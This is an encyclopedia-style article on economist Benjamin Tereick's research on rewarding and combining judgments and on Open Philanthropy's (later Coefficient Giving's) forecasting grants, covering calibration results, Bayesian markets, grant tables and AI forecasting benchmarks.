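# Benjamin Tereick and Open Philanthropy's funding of forecasting research

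## Tereick's career and Open Philanthropy's forecasting program

Benjamin Tereick is an economist who studied how to reward and combine people's judgments. In August 2023 he began leading forecasting grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, an American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grants supported judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate the probability of a future event using their own judgment rather than a statistical model alone, and the estimates are scored once the outcome is known. The program funded forecasting websites, tournaments and research in the hope that better probabilities would improve high-stakes decisions. People in and around the field still disagree about how much it improved them. Coefficient Giving closed the program as a separate fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

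### From economics to grantmaking

Tereick studied philosophy and economics at Bayreuth, then earned a master's degree at the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands and a doctorate at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2021. On his research site, he lists Aurélien Baillon and Dražen Prelec as his supervisors and places his work between experimental economics and microeconomic theory. His doctoral papers are about crowdsourcing, meaning how to get useful answers from many people and combine them.

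He then became a postdoctoral fellow at the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University, where he studied how to reward people for forecasts about catastrophes and the distant future, and how to combine those forecasts. Such forecasts are hard to reward because nobody can pay or score a forecaster for accuracy about the year 2100 in time for it to matter. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, had encountered a related problem as a funder. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it, partly because so many of the forecasts were too vague to judge.

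Tereick left academic research in 2023 and describes most of his papers as inactive. Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*, a staff page from before the closure, lists his title as Associate Program Officer, Forecasting. He ran the forecasting grants and the organization's internal forecasting system. Neither he nor Coefficient Giving appears to have said publicly what his role has been since March 2026.

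### The funder and its early forecasting grants

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history its staff worked mainly for Good Ventures, but by 2025 they were also advising many other donors. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives this as the main reason for renaming the organization Coefficient Giving. The organization also turned its programs into funds that outside donors could join, so the forecasting program was called the Forecasting Fund in its last months.

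Forecasting was a small part of the organization's giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, the program's page under the old name, reports 31 grants totaling a little over $44 million.

The grants started in 2015, long before Open Philanthropy had a forecasting program. Muehlhauser's team took charge of them because people worried about AI were among those who most wanted probabilities about the future. In 2019, for instance, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines many people's forecasts (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Other early funding went to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, and to the platform INFER.

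Much of the case for funding forecasting came from Tetlock's research. He found that forecasts of events such as elections and geopolitical crises become more accurate when organizers select people with good records, train them and combine their answers. People with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments are called "superforecasters". Most of the evidence comes from questions that resolved within about a year, so it does not by itself show that superforecasters are better than other people at forecasting decades ahead.

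Open Philanthropy announced forecasting as a separate focus area on 19 February 2024. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024), the announcement, lists two full-time staff, Tereick and Javier Prieto, the latter of whom had moved over from Muehlhauser's team. An earlier version of the program's page dates the launch to 2023, presumably counting from Tereick's arrival. Besides making grants, the two took on the job of looking after the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's own staff make.

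### How well did Open Philanthropy's own staff forecast?

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers have recorded numerical forecasts about their grants since early 2016. Prieto analyzed the results in June 2022, before Tereick joined, and they illustrate what forecasting can offer an organization.

When a staff member recommends a grant, the write-up has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability, a statement and a date. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. After the grant is approved, the forecasts go into a database, and the same staff member usually marks them true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reproduces Muehlhauser's reasons for the practice, which include clearer communication (a grant that "seems likely"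 to succeed could mean 55% or 90%) and some feedback in work whose final impact is hard to measure.

Prieto used two measures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes: events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all *n* forecasts:

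Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Prieto also presented the results at a Global Priorities Institute workshop on forecasting existential risks, and included a mock entry for the audience that gave a 40% chance that the institute would run such a workshop by July 2022. The entry was scored True, with the comment "I'm here!" That forecast would add (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the sum, more than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would add.

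By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, but only 743 of those had been judged true or false.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
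| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

This is good calibration for people whose main job is something else. Prieto singles out one exception, the row with the highest confidence, where only five of the eight events that staff thought nearly certain happened. Even with so few forecasts, the 90% interval for that row runs from roughly 35% to 83%, which points to overconfidence. This interval uses the same method as Prieto's error bars, which treats every true frequency as equally likely beforehand. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Prieto looked for overconfidence across the whole range and found some evidence of it. A line through the ten points had a slope between 0.772 and 0.996 (a 95% confidence interval), where a slope of 1 would mean that the frequency of outcomes rises as fast as the stated probabilities.

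The Brier score is less flattering. It came to 0.217, against the 0.25 of somebody who always says 50%. Prieto split it into three parts in the workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022):

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities forecasters gave and how often events given those probabilities happened, and here it was almost zero. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened overall, which was about half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that will happen from events that won't, and it was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 for these events. A forecaster who gives every coin toss 50% has excellent calibration but no resolution, and the staff's forecasts were somewhat similar. A quarter of them scored worse than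 a forecast of 50% would have.

According to Muehlhauser, calibration comes from knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, which people can learn through reflection and training, while resolution takes research on each question. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. If he is right, staff could have scored better by spending more time on them, but Prieto was unsure the improvement was worth the time.

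These scores are hard to compare with those of outside forecasters. Untrained first-year participants in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 on the same scale, and the Metaculus community averaged 0.150 on yes-or-no questions. But both groups answered different questions and could update their forecasts as news came in, whereas Open Philanthropy's grantmakers forecast once and never revised. Forecasts several years out were about as accurate as short-range ones, although one would expect them to be less accurate. Prieto suspects that staff only made long-range forecasts when the question looked manageable. In any case, about half of the forecasts were for two years ahead or less.

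Two weaknesses are more serious than the choice of comparison. The person who wrote a forecast usually also scored it, and so could unintentionally pick easy questions or interpret ambiguous results generously. The analysis also left out 45% of the forecasts that had come due. Some had unclear wording or conditions that were never met, and many others belonged to active grants and were waiting for a renewal. There is no reason to think the missing forecasts resemble the rest, and it's hard to say in which direction they would change the result.

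The figures also stop in 2022. Tereick's announcement promised that the team would occasionally publish insights from the internal system, but no later accuracy report seems to have appeared, and Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* refers readers only to Prieto's. It is not publicly known whether staff forecasts became more accurate after Tereick took over, but Prieto saw no sign of improvement over time in the earlier ones.

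### From accurate forecasts to useful ones

Prieto's slides are more open than the published report about whether any of this helped. According to the slides, some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions because they had so little to do with decisions. Precise questions that were easy to score tended not to be the important ones. Prieto also feared that once staff treated the score as a target, they would start gaming it, perhaps without noticing. Even perfect foresight would not guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. A Brier score also gives a trivial hiring milestone the same weight as the success of the whole grant. As one possible remedy, Prieto suggested that grantmakers forecast less about single grants and more about broad questions of strategy.

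This is the problem of decision relevance, meaning whether a forecast could change, or did change, what a decision-maker does. The program that Tereick came to lead had it written into its goals. Open Philanthropy wanted, first, more high-quality forecasts on questions that bear on high-stakes decisions, above all those about existential and global catastrophic risks. It also wanted to make sure that the relevant decision-makers took those forecasts into account. It expected to fund four kinds of project:

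- forecasting platforms and practical tools, including tools that use AI to make predictions better or cheaper
- research on forecasting methods, especially for questions whose answers are difficult to adjudicate
- tournaments on questions that matter to the funder's other focus areas
- efforts to get institutions to adopt forecasting in high-stakes settings, particularly where catastrophic risks are concerned

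Only the adoption projects serve the second goal directly. Tournaments come close, because Open Philanthropy's own grantmakers are among the people who could use the answers. Platforms and research take more steps to influence a decision. Somebody has to build the tool or prove the method, somebody else has to apply it to the right question, and a third person with the power to act has to believe the result.

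In the announcement, the team said it was uncertain which type of project was most promising and would probably fund a variety of approaches. It planned to keep supporting research and the forecasting community because it considered both prerequisites for high-impact forecasting. That is a reasonable position for a new program, but it means a grant could count as a success for years without any decision-maker having looked at a forecast. The team invited work on global health as well as catastrophic risks, while the later program page puts much more weight on catastrophic risks, with AI and biotechnology as its examples. In these areas, outcomes may also come too late to score forecasters, a problem Tereick had been working on at Oxford.

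## Theory and experiment: Tereick's research on rewarding and combining judgments

Tereick began working on this problem before Oxford, in his doctoral thesis at Rotterdam. *Making Crowds Wiser* (Tereick, 2021) separates two difficulties in using what a large group knows. The incentive problem is how to reward people so that they look for information and report it honestly. The aggregation problem is how to combine conflicting answers into one decision. Majority voting, the obvious method, can go badly wrong. For example, if one mathematician finds a counterexample to a conjecture, the conjecture is false, no matter how many colleagues saw nothing wrong with it.

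### When the event resolves

Both problems are easier when the outcome will be known soon. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. But paying a large crowd this way gets expensive. Letting people bet against each other would be cheaper, but perfectly rational people shouldn't accept such bets, because an equally rational person's willingness to take the other side is a reason to reconsider.

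The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way around this in 2003, the logarithmic market scoring rule. An organizer posts an opening probability, and participants change it one after another. Someone who moves it from *r*₀ to *r*₁ receives the following amount if the event happens:

payoff = log *r*₁ − log *r*₀

If the event does not happen, the formula uses 1 − *r*₁ and 1 − *r*₀ instead. Each participant in effect pays the previous participant's score and receives their own, so the scores for all probabilities between the first and last cancel out. The organizer's maximum loss is therefore the same with 100,000 forecasters as with five.

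A participant could post a false probability to mislead the others, then profit from correcting it later. Earlier work had dealt with this problem for yes-or-no questions where everyone has all their information at the start. Tereick proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes and people keep learning new things, honest, immediate reporting is still an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating from it as long as the others don't. The proof requires that participants' information be independent given the outcome. It also covers only a restricted market, whose organizer knows enough to refuse any probability that no possible information could justify. Real markets don't have this restriction, and Tereick names the unrestricted version as the important next thing to study.

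In any case, the rule pays nobody until the event resolves.

### Betting on other people's answers

Some questions never resolve, or not in time to reward anyone. Tereick's examples include whether humanity will spread to other star systems before 2200 and how world history would have gone if the Mongol Empire had persisted. The third chapter of the thesis, written with Baillon and Tong Wang, proposes a method for such questions. A later version, *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025), appeared in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*. The method builds on the "Bayesian market", which Baillon introduced in 2017 and in which people bet on each other's answers instead of on the event. It works like this:

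1. Each participant privately endorses or rejects a statement, such as "extraterrestrial life exists".
2. The organizer draws a random price between 0% and 100% for each participant. Endorsers may buy an asset at their price, and rejecters may sell it at theirs.
3. The asset is worth the share of the other participants who endorsed the statement. Somebody who buys at 34% gains 11 points if 45% of the others endorse.
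4. A trade goes through only if somebody on the other side accepted a compatible price and at least one other person gave the same answer as the trader.
5. The organizer looks at which side made money and adopts that side's answer.

Participants trade only through the organizer, so they can't learn much from the other side's willingness to bet. The method therefore avoids the objection to betting among rational people. The organizer typically loses money in this role.

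The method works only if endorsers expect a higher endorsement rate than rejecters do. In the model, everyone has a piece of private evidence, and evidence for the statement is more common if the statement is true. Someone who holds such evidence therefore becomes more confident that the statement is true and expects more people to hold similar evidence. Rejecters reason the same way from evidence against the statement. Both groups may still expect endorsers to be a minority.

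### A worked example

Suppose that 45% of people will endorse a statement if it is true and 20% if it is false, and that everybody starts from even odds. By Bayes' rule, endorsers and rejecters then give the statement these probabilities:

Endorsers: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) ≈ 69%

Rejecters: 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.80) ≈ 41%

This satisfies an assumption of the method, that one piece of evidence is enough to put endorsers above 50% and rejecters below it. The endorsement rates they expect are averages of 45% and 20%, weighted by these probabilities:

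Endorsers: 0.69 × 45% + 0.31 × 20% ≈ 37%

Rejecters: 0.41 × 45% + 0.59 × 20% ≈ 30%

At a price of 34%, endorsers are happy to buy and rejecters are happy to sell.

| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate | 45% | 20% |
| Answer of the majority | False (wrong) | False (right) |
| Buyer's profit at 34% | +11 points | −14 points |
| Seller's profit at 34% | −11 points | +14 points |
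| Answer of the side that profits | True (right) | False (right) |

The majority rejects the statement whether or not it is true, so its verdict carries no information. The profits, however, show which side is right. Each side's expectation is an average of the two possible rates, so the actual rate always falls outside the range between the two expectations. The side that is right about the statement therefore profits at any price both sides accept.

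Lying doesn't increase a person's payoff either. An endorser who posed as a rejecter could only sell, and would only want to sell at prices above 37%, where no endorser is buying. The exception is when everyone reports the opposite of what they believe. Nobody then gains by switching to honesty, and the payoffs are the same as when everyone is honest. Baillon, Tereick and Wang consider it natural for people to settle on honesty.

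The range in which both sides trade is only about seven points wide here. Prices are drawn at random from the whole scale, so roughly seven people in a hundred will get a price inside that range, and a small group may produce no trades. The method therefore also uses the offers that people refused. It fits supply and demand curves to all the decisions, estimates the prices at which each side would stop trading, and calculates which side would have profited. In simulations with error-free participants, this version gave the right answer about 80% of the time with 20 people and 95% with 300.

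The underlying comparison comes from the "surprisingly popular" algorithm, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the algorithm selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. In the example, the average prediction would be about 33% if the statement is true, so the actual 45% is surprisingly high. Following the money uses simple bets to reveal the same predictions, and also gives people a financial reason to answer honestly.

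### The urn experiment

The authors tested the method on US students recruited online in August 2019. According to Tereick's thesis, 473 of them used the betting market and 462 answered the questions for the surprisingly popular algorithm. Each did 15 of 30 tasks. Each task showed two urns with different mixes of yellow and blue balls, for example 45 yellow balls out of 100 in one and 20 in the other. The computer picked an urn at random, and each participant drew one ball from it and guessed which urn it was. Participants in the betting market then accepted or refused a bet on how many people in a group of 100 would make the same guess, while the others predicted the number.

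In 24 of the tasks, both urns had the same majority color, so honest voters would give the same verdict whichever urn the computer had picked. The authors assembled 1,000 random groups of 100 for each task and urn, and counted how often each method identified the correct urn.

| Method | Majority should be right (6 tasks) | Majority is uninformative (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, market participants | 99.7% | 53.8% |
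| Majority vote, other participants | 95.7% | 51.0% |
| Surprisingly popular algorithm | 93.2% | 73.9% |
| Follow the money, average profits | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Follow the money, fitted curves | 91.5% | 75.0% |

The version with fitted curves did about as well as the surprisingly popular algorithm, with no statistically significant difference in either column, although it used only a yes-or-no bet instead of a numerical prediction. But it needs bigger groups. With 20 people, it was less accurate than the algorithm on both kinds of task.

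Whether following the money beats a plain vote depends on how often majorities mislead. Among market participants, following the money lowered accuracy by about 8 points on questions where the majority should be right and raised it by about 21 points on questions where the majority was uninformative. At those rates, it is more accurate overall if the majority is uninformative on more than roughly 28% of questions. In the experiment, that share was 80%. The share among real unresolvable questions is hard to estimate because nobody finds out which majorities were wrong.

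The experiment is better evidence on aggregation than on incentives. Participants in the market guessed the urn their ball indicated 87.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% in the other group, where payments did not reward honest guesses. There is therefore no sign that the market made anyone more honest. This is unsurprising, since these students had no reason to lie about the color of a ball. The stakes were also tiny, as each additional honest guess was associated with only about one penny more in earnings.

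Participants accepted about 30% of the bets that were certain to lose if everybody else was honest. It is encouraging that the fitted curves could recover the right answer from such noisy decisions. The noise also explains why the simpler calculation from average profits did so much worse.

### More than two answers

Following the money works only for yes-or-no questions. With Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and Blake Riley, Tereick developed a different reward scheme, choice-matching, for multiple-choice questions with any number of answers. Participants answer the main question and also do a second task that the organizer can score. Usually this is predicting how many other people will choose each answer. The payment combines two scores:

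payment = *λ* × (own prediction score) + (1 − *λ*) × (average prediction score of others who gave the same answer)

The organizer chooses *λ*, a number between 0 and 1. Nobody receives anything unless the other participants have between them chosen every available answer.

The second term rewards honesty. People who share a view will probably make similar predictions about everyone else, and participants consider their own prediction the best one. They therefore expect the people who really agree with them to score highest, and they can share in that score by giving their true answer. The authors prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people with the same view have roughly the same expectations and people with different views have different ones. They did not run an experiment. Choice-matching may get honest answers out of people, but it does not show which answer is right, so the aggregation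 problem remains open.

The thesis ends with an idea for using the method on long-range forecasts. People would say whether a crewed mission will reach another star system before 2200, and would also bet in an ordinary prediction market on nearer events, such as a Mars landing by 2035. The payment for the long-range forecast would be the average market profit of everyone who made the same forecast. This would reward forecasters within their lifetimes, but it is only a sketch, and a problem the authors raise applies to it. They note that in a survey about occupations, people might pretend to be labor economists, because labor economists are good at predicting how common each occupation is. Similarly, if people expected skeptics about space travel to do best in the short-range market, everyone would have a reason to pose as a skeptic.

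### Asking people what would change their minds

The last method in the thesis is for small groups. Tereick introduces it with the example of a jury. The defendant is well-spoken and has expensive lawyers, so each juror has an 80% chance of favoring acquittal if the defendant is innocent, but still a 65% chance if guilty. A large jury that follows the majority will acquit every time. The surprisingly popular algorithm would reach the right verdict, but the proof of this applies to infinitely large groups. In a small jury, the share of votes for acquittal can easily differ from 80% or 65% by chance.

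Tereick's alternative, "self-aggregation", asks people to vote and to say how many opposing votes would change their mind. The group adopts an answer if its votes reach the average threshold. If everyone reasons perfectly, no other rule does better. The gain over the surprisingly popular algorithm can be very small. In the jury example, with even odds of guilt, the best cutoff for acquittal is about 73% of the votes, and the algorithm's cutoff is 72.5%. If the two rates were 90% and 40% instead, a jury of 15 should require at least 11 votes to acquit, but the algorithm would require only 10.

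To test this, Tereick had 598 British and American students solve urn problems and combined their answers in random groups of five. Some students also saw a publicly drawn ball, which represented information that everybody shares. The accuracy figures are averages over 100 tasks.

| Method | Accuracy with perfect reasoning | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aggregation | 87.1% | 82.3% |
| Surprisingly popular algorithm | 83.7% | 83.2% |
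| Majority vote weighted by confidence | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Average confidence | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| Majority vote | 81.5% | 76.6% |

Self-aggregation lost its entire theoretical lead and finished slightly but significantly behind the surprisingly popular algorithm. The main reason seems to be that its question is hard to answer. People set their thresholds too close to the middle of the scale, by Tereick's estimate more than halfway from the correct answer to the midpoint. Their predictions of other people's draws moved only about a third of the way. This pull toward the middle can't be the full explanation, because it should not have hurt the average-confidence method, which also did worse than it should in theory.

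Tereick takes the results as support for asking people about other people's judgments. Both methods that do so clearly beat a plain majority vote. But weighting votes by confidence is much simpler, and the surprisingly popular algorithm's lead over it was not statistically significant across all the tasks.

### Would these methods work for forecasts of catastrophe?

Both experiments used urns so that the theory's assumptions would hold. This was a sensible way to test whether ordinary people reason well enough for the methods to work, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for questions people care about. There are several reasons to doubt that they hold for questions about catastrophes.

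The most basic problem is that catastrophes are unlikely. Following the money works only if evidence for a statement makes people think it is probably true. Suppose people have the same evidence as in the worked example but start by giving a catastrophe a 5% chance. Someone with worrying evidence would move up to about 11% and, if honest, still answer no. With everyone rejecting the statement, nobody would trade, and the method would miss the worrying evidence. That evidence would have to be more than 19 times as common in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one to push anyone past 50%. The surprisingly popular algorithm has a similar problem in small groups. Tereick showed that it can perform very poorly there when one answer is much more likely from the start.

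Even when the method works, it produces only a yes or a no, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, calls Bayesian markets very promising for practical use and suggests running several of them to get around the yes-or-no format. One could ask whether the risk is above 1%, above 5% and so on. But it is unclear what would make a statement like "the risk is above 5%" true, and the theory requires a truth that people's evidence can point to.

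The assumptions about information are also demanding. Participants need to know how common each kind of evidence would be if the statement were true or false, although the organizer doesn't. The experiment showed them these percentages on the screen, but nobody has them for an engineered pandemic. The model also treats each person's evidence as an independent clue, whereas experts on a risk have mostly read the same papers. If those papers share a mistake, adding more experts would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Baillon, Tereick and Wang say the method fails if people discuss their private evidence publicly or form coalitions, and open discussion is a large part of how researchers work. A group of 100 people with real expertise in one catastrophic risk may also be hard to find.

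A more recent proposal, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), avoids the yes-or-no format by letting people report probabilities one after another in a market that may close at random after any report. All but a few participants are paid according to how close they came to the final prediction, which stands in for the truth because the last person has seen the most information. The other difficulties remain. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda that calls this the most promising approach so far to a related problem, lists the assumptions its author finds worrying. Traders must have the same starting beliefs about all the evidence, must not care how things turn out, and must not change the outcome through their predictions. The last two are especially hard to accept for catastrophes, since everyone has a stake in the outcome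 and people make such forecasts partly to prevent it.

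## The grant record and what the funded projects measured

Of the main forecasting grants Open Philanthropy made after Tereick arrived, only the largest, to FRI, dealt directly with the difficulty of forecasting catastrophes. The others paid for websites, software, AI systems and workshops.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2,750,000 | Improving its public forecasting platform |
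| May 2024 | Sage | $550,000 | Forecasting software such as Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions |
| August 2024 | RAND | $3,400,000 | A forecasting platform to inform RAND's own work, over two years |
| September 2024 | Mantic | $610,000 | Making language models better forecasters and applying them to AI governance |
| September 2024 | Swift Centre | $200,000 | Workshops for UK policymakers and a public report |
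| February 2025 | FRI | $10,080,000 | Research on forecasting methods and existential risks, over three years |
| May 2025 | FutureSearch | $356,000 | Research on generating forecasting questions automatically |

These add up to $17.9 million. A $33,000 grant paid for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, to run a session on forecasting at the 2025 Munich Security Conference.

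Tereick is named in only one grant description, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* (2024), as the person who recommended the grant. It was formally a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he chose to spend it on a platform. Tereick led the forecasting team and presumably had a say in the other grants too, but their published descriptions credit only the organization.

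The record for 2025 may be incomplete. A commenter on the forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* put the fund's grants for that year at $15.9 million, without a breakdown. The two 2025 grants in the table total $10.4 million, which leaves about $5.5 million that can't be matched to named grants. The higher figure is plausible, because Metaculus had received successive platform grants of $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million, and another like these would account for at least half of the difference.

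The post estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, more than twice the $44 million on Open Philanthropy's program page. The estimate includes other funders, and its author compiled at least some of it from grant spreadsheets. One of the post's examples was wrong. It said the Swift Centre had received millions, but someone from the center replied that it had earned most of its income from clients.

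### How the money divides

| Type of work | Recipients | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | FRI | $10.08 million | 56% |
| Platforms and tools | Metaculus, Sage, RAND | $6.70 million | 37% |
| AI forecasting | Mantic, FutureSearch | $0.97 million | 5% |
| Adoption by institutions | Swift Centre, International Institute for Strategic Studies | $0.23 million | 1% |

The share for adoption, the smallest, depends heavily on how one classifies RAND. RAND's platform is software, but an influential policy institute asked for it, and the institute's own staff were supposed to use it. Counting RAND under adoption raises that share to 20% and lowers the share for platforms and tools to 18%.

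FRI is also hard to put in one category. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists basic research on how to forecast existential risks, along with estimates of those risks, a search for early warning signs, and work to make forecasts more relevant to policy. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated* that most of the institute's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research. AI therefore made up a much larger share of the program than the 5% in the table.

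Platforms and research received at least 74% of the money in these grants, even if RAND is counted as adoption. This supports the complaint by the Swift Centre's representative that funders had put the vast majority of the money into platforms and research. The representative also said that they had never funded the use of forecasting in real decisions, which is too strong, because the Swift Centre itself received $200,000 to teach policymakers. That sum may be small partly because a series of workshops costs much less than a website with thousands of users.

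The program's last major plan would have moved it further towards AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8–10 million for AI forecasting and for tools that support sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers. That is eight to ten times what Mantic and FutureSearch had received together. Typical grants would have been between $100,000 and $1 million. Applications closed on 6 February 2026, and on 25 February the organization announced it was winding down the fund. It kept reviewing the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned.

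### Forecasting grants from the AI program

Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI paid for forecasting as well. Its grants included the following:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | $1,071,000 | A panel of AI experts to forecast harmful capabilities and milestones, over two years |
| Metaculus | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |
| FRI | $358,850 | Defining and forecasting "tripwire" evaluations, tests that would show that an AI system has gained a dangerous ability |
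| FRI | $100,000 | A benchmark of language models' forecasting, with Jacob Steinhardt's lab |

The four grants total $2.06 million. Open Philanthropy funded the Metaculus tournaments and the benchmark through a call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. No published source connects Tereick with any of the grants.

The forecasting and AI programs overlap somewhat. Open Philanthropy described its $100,000 contract with Metaculus for an AI forecasting tournament as part of its AI work, but its grants database later listed it under forecasting. FRI could also have used its general support for projects that the AI program had helped to start. Coefficient Giving now makes some of its forecasting grants through its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

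The best-known measurements of forecasting accuracy come from projects that the AI program at least partly funded, or from work that began before Tereick arrived, which matters for judging his program.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, and the write-up later won a $75,000 prize from Open Philanthropy. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks, forecast the chance of human extinction and of dozens of nearer-term events. They forecast first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

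Superforecasters and experts still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Nobody can score those numbers, but some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg calls typical experts' and superforecasters' accuracy on AI capabilities underwhelming because they often underestimate progress.

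The extinction forecasts may also have been too low, but the tournament offers only limited support for this. According to Rosenberg, it showed that participants' disagreements about AI's effects were not about progress on AI benchmarks. Someone could have expected the gold medal in 2025 and still have thought extinction very unlikely. The errors are a reason to distrust both groups' sense of how fast AI is moving, but a poor basis for choosing a particular probability of extinction.

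### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI now surveys people about AI repeatedly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which appears to be the expert panel that the AI program funded. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. With repeated surveys, FRI can see how people change their minds and can score early answers while later ones are still coming in, which is an advantage over a single tournament.

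In the fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026, panelists predicted when AI would overtake the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on FRI's benchmark by 2028. The other groups expected it to take longer. Panelists also disagreed about how much such a result would mean.

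Rosenberg says that most forecasters have so far substantially underestimated AI's capabilities. Exceptions include studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The evidence is less clear for AI's adoption, social effects and risks. FRI hopes to use LEAP to identify the people who forecast AI best, which would be more helpful than knowing that the average expert underestimates how fast AI advances.

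However, surprisingly few of the panel's experts predict the kind of sweeping change that leaders of AI companies talk about. If that change arrives, LEAP will show that most experts were wrong, but it will have few forecasts to compare from people who expected it. Rosenberg wants to recruit more people who do.

### Can AI forecast as well as the best people?

FRI's benchmark, ForecastBench, asks AI systems and people for probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes the scores, describes two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. "Dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and records of armed conflict.

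In 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the general public and the best language models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the superforecasters' Brier score as 0.096, compared with about 0.121 for the public. The best language models scored 0.122 when given the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 without it.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could no longer distinguish several AI systems from the superforecaster median, as it reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For Cassi AI's system, the one-sided *p*-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance 41% of the time. For two entries from xAI, the values were 0.16 and 0.15. These tests can't prove that the scores are equal, but FRI considers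 parity a better description of the results than a lead for AI.

Such systems are usually ordinary language models inside what Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. Mantic's grant was for this kind of work. FutureSearch's grant addressed developers' need for a large supply of questions that resolve soon, which they use to train and test such systems.

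The most prominent objection to FRI's result comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from one round in 2024. AI systems have answered newer questions, so FRI has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was, and the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 to address this weakness.

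As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted, the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This also favors the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than its individual members. A system that matches the median is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

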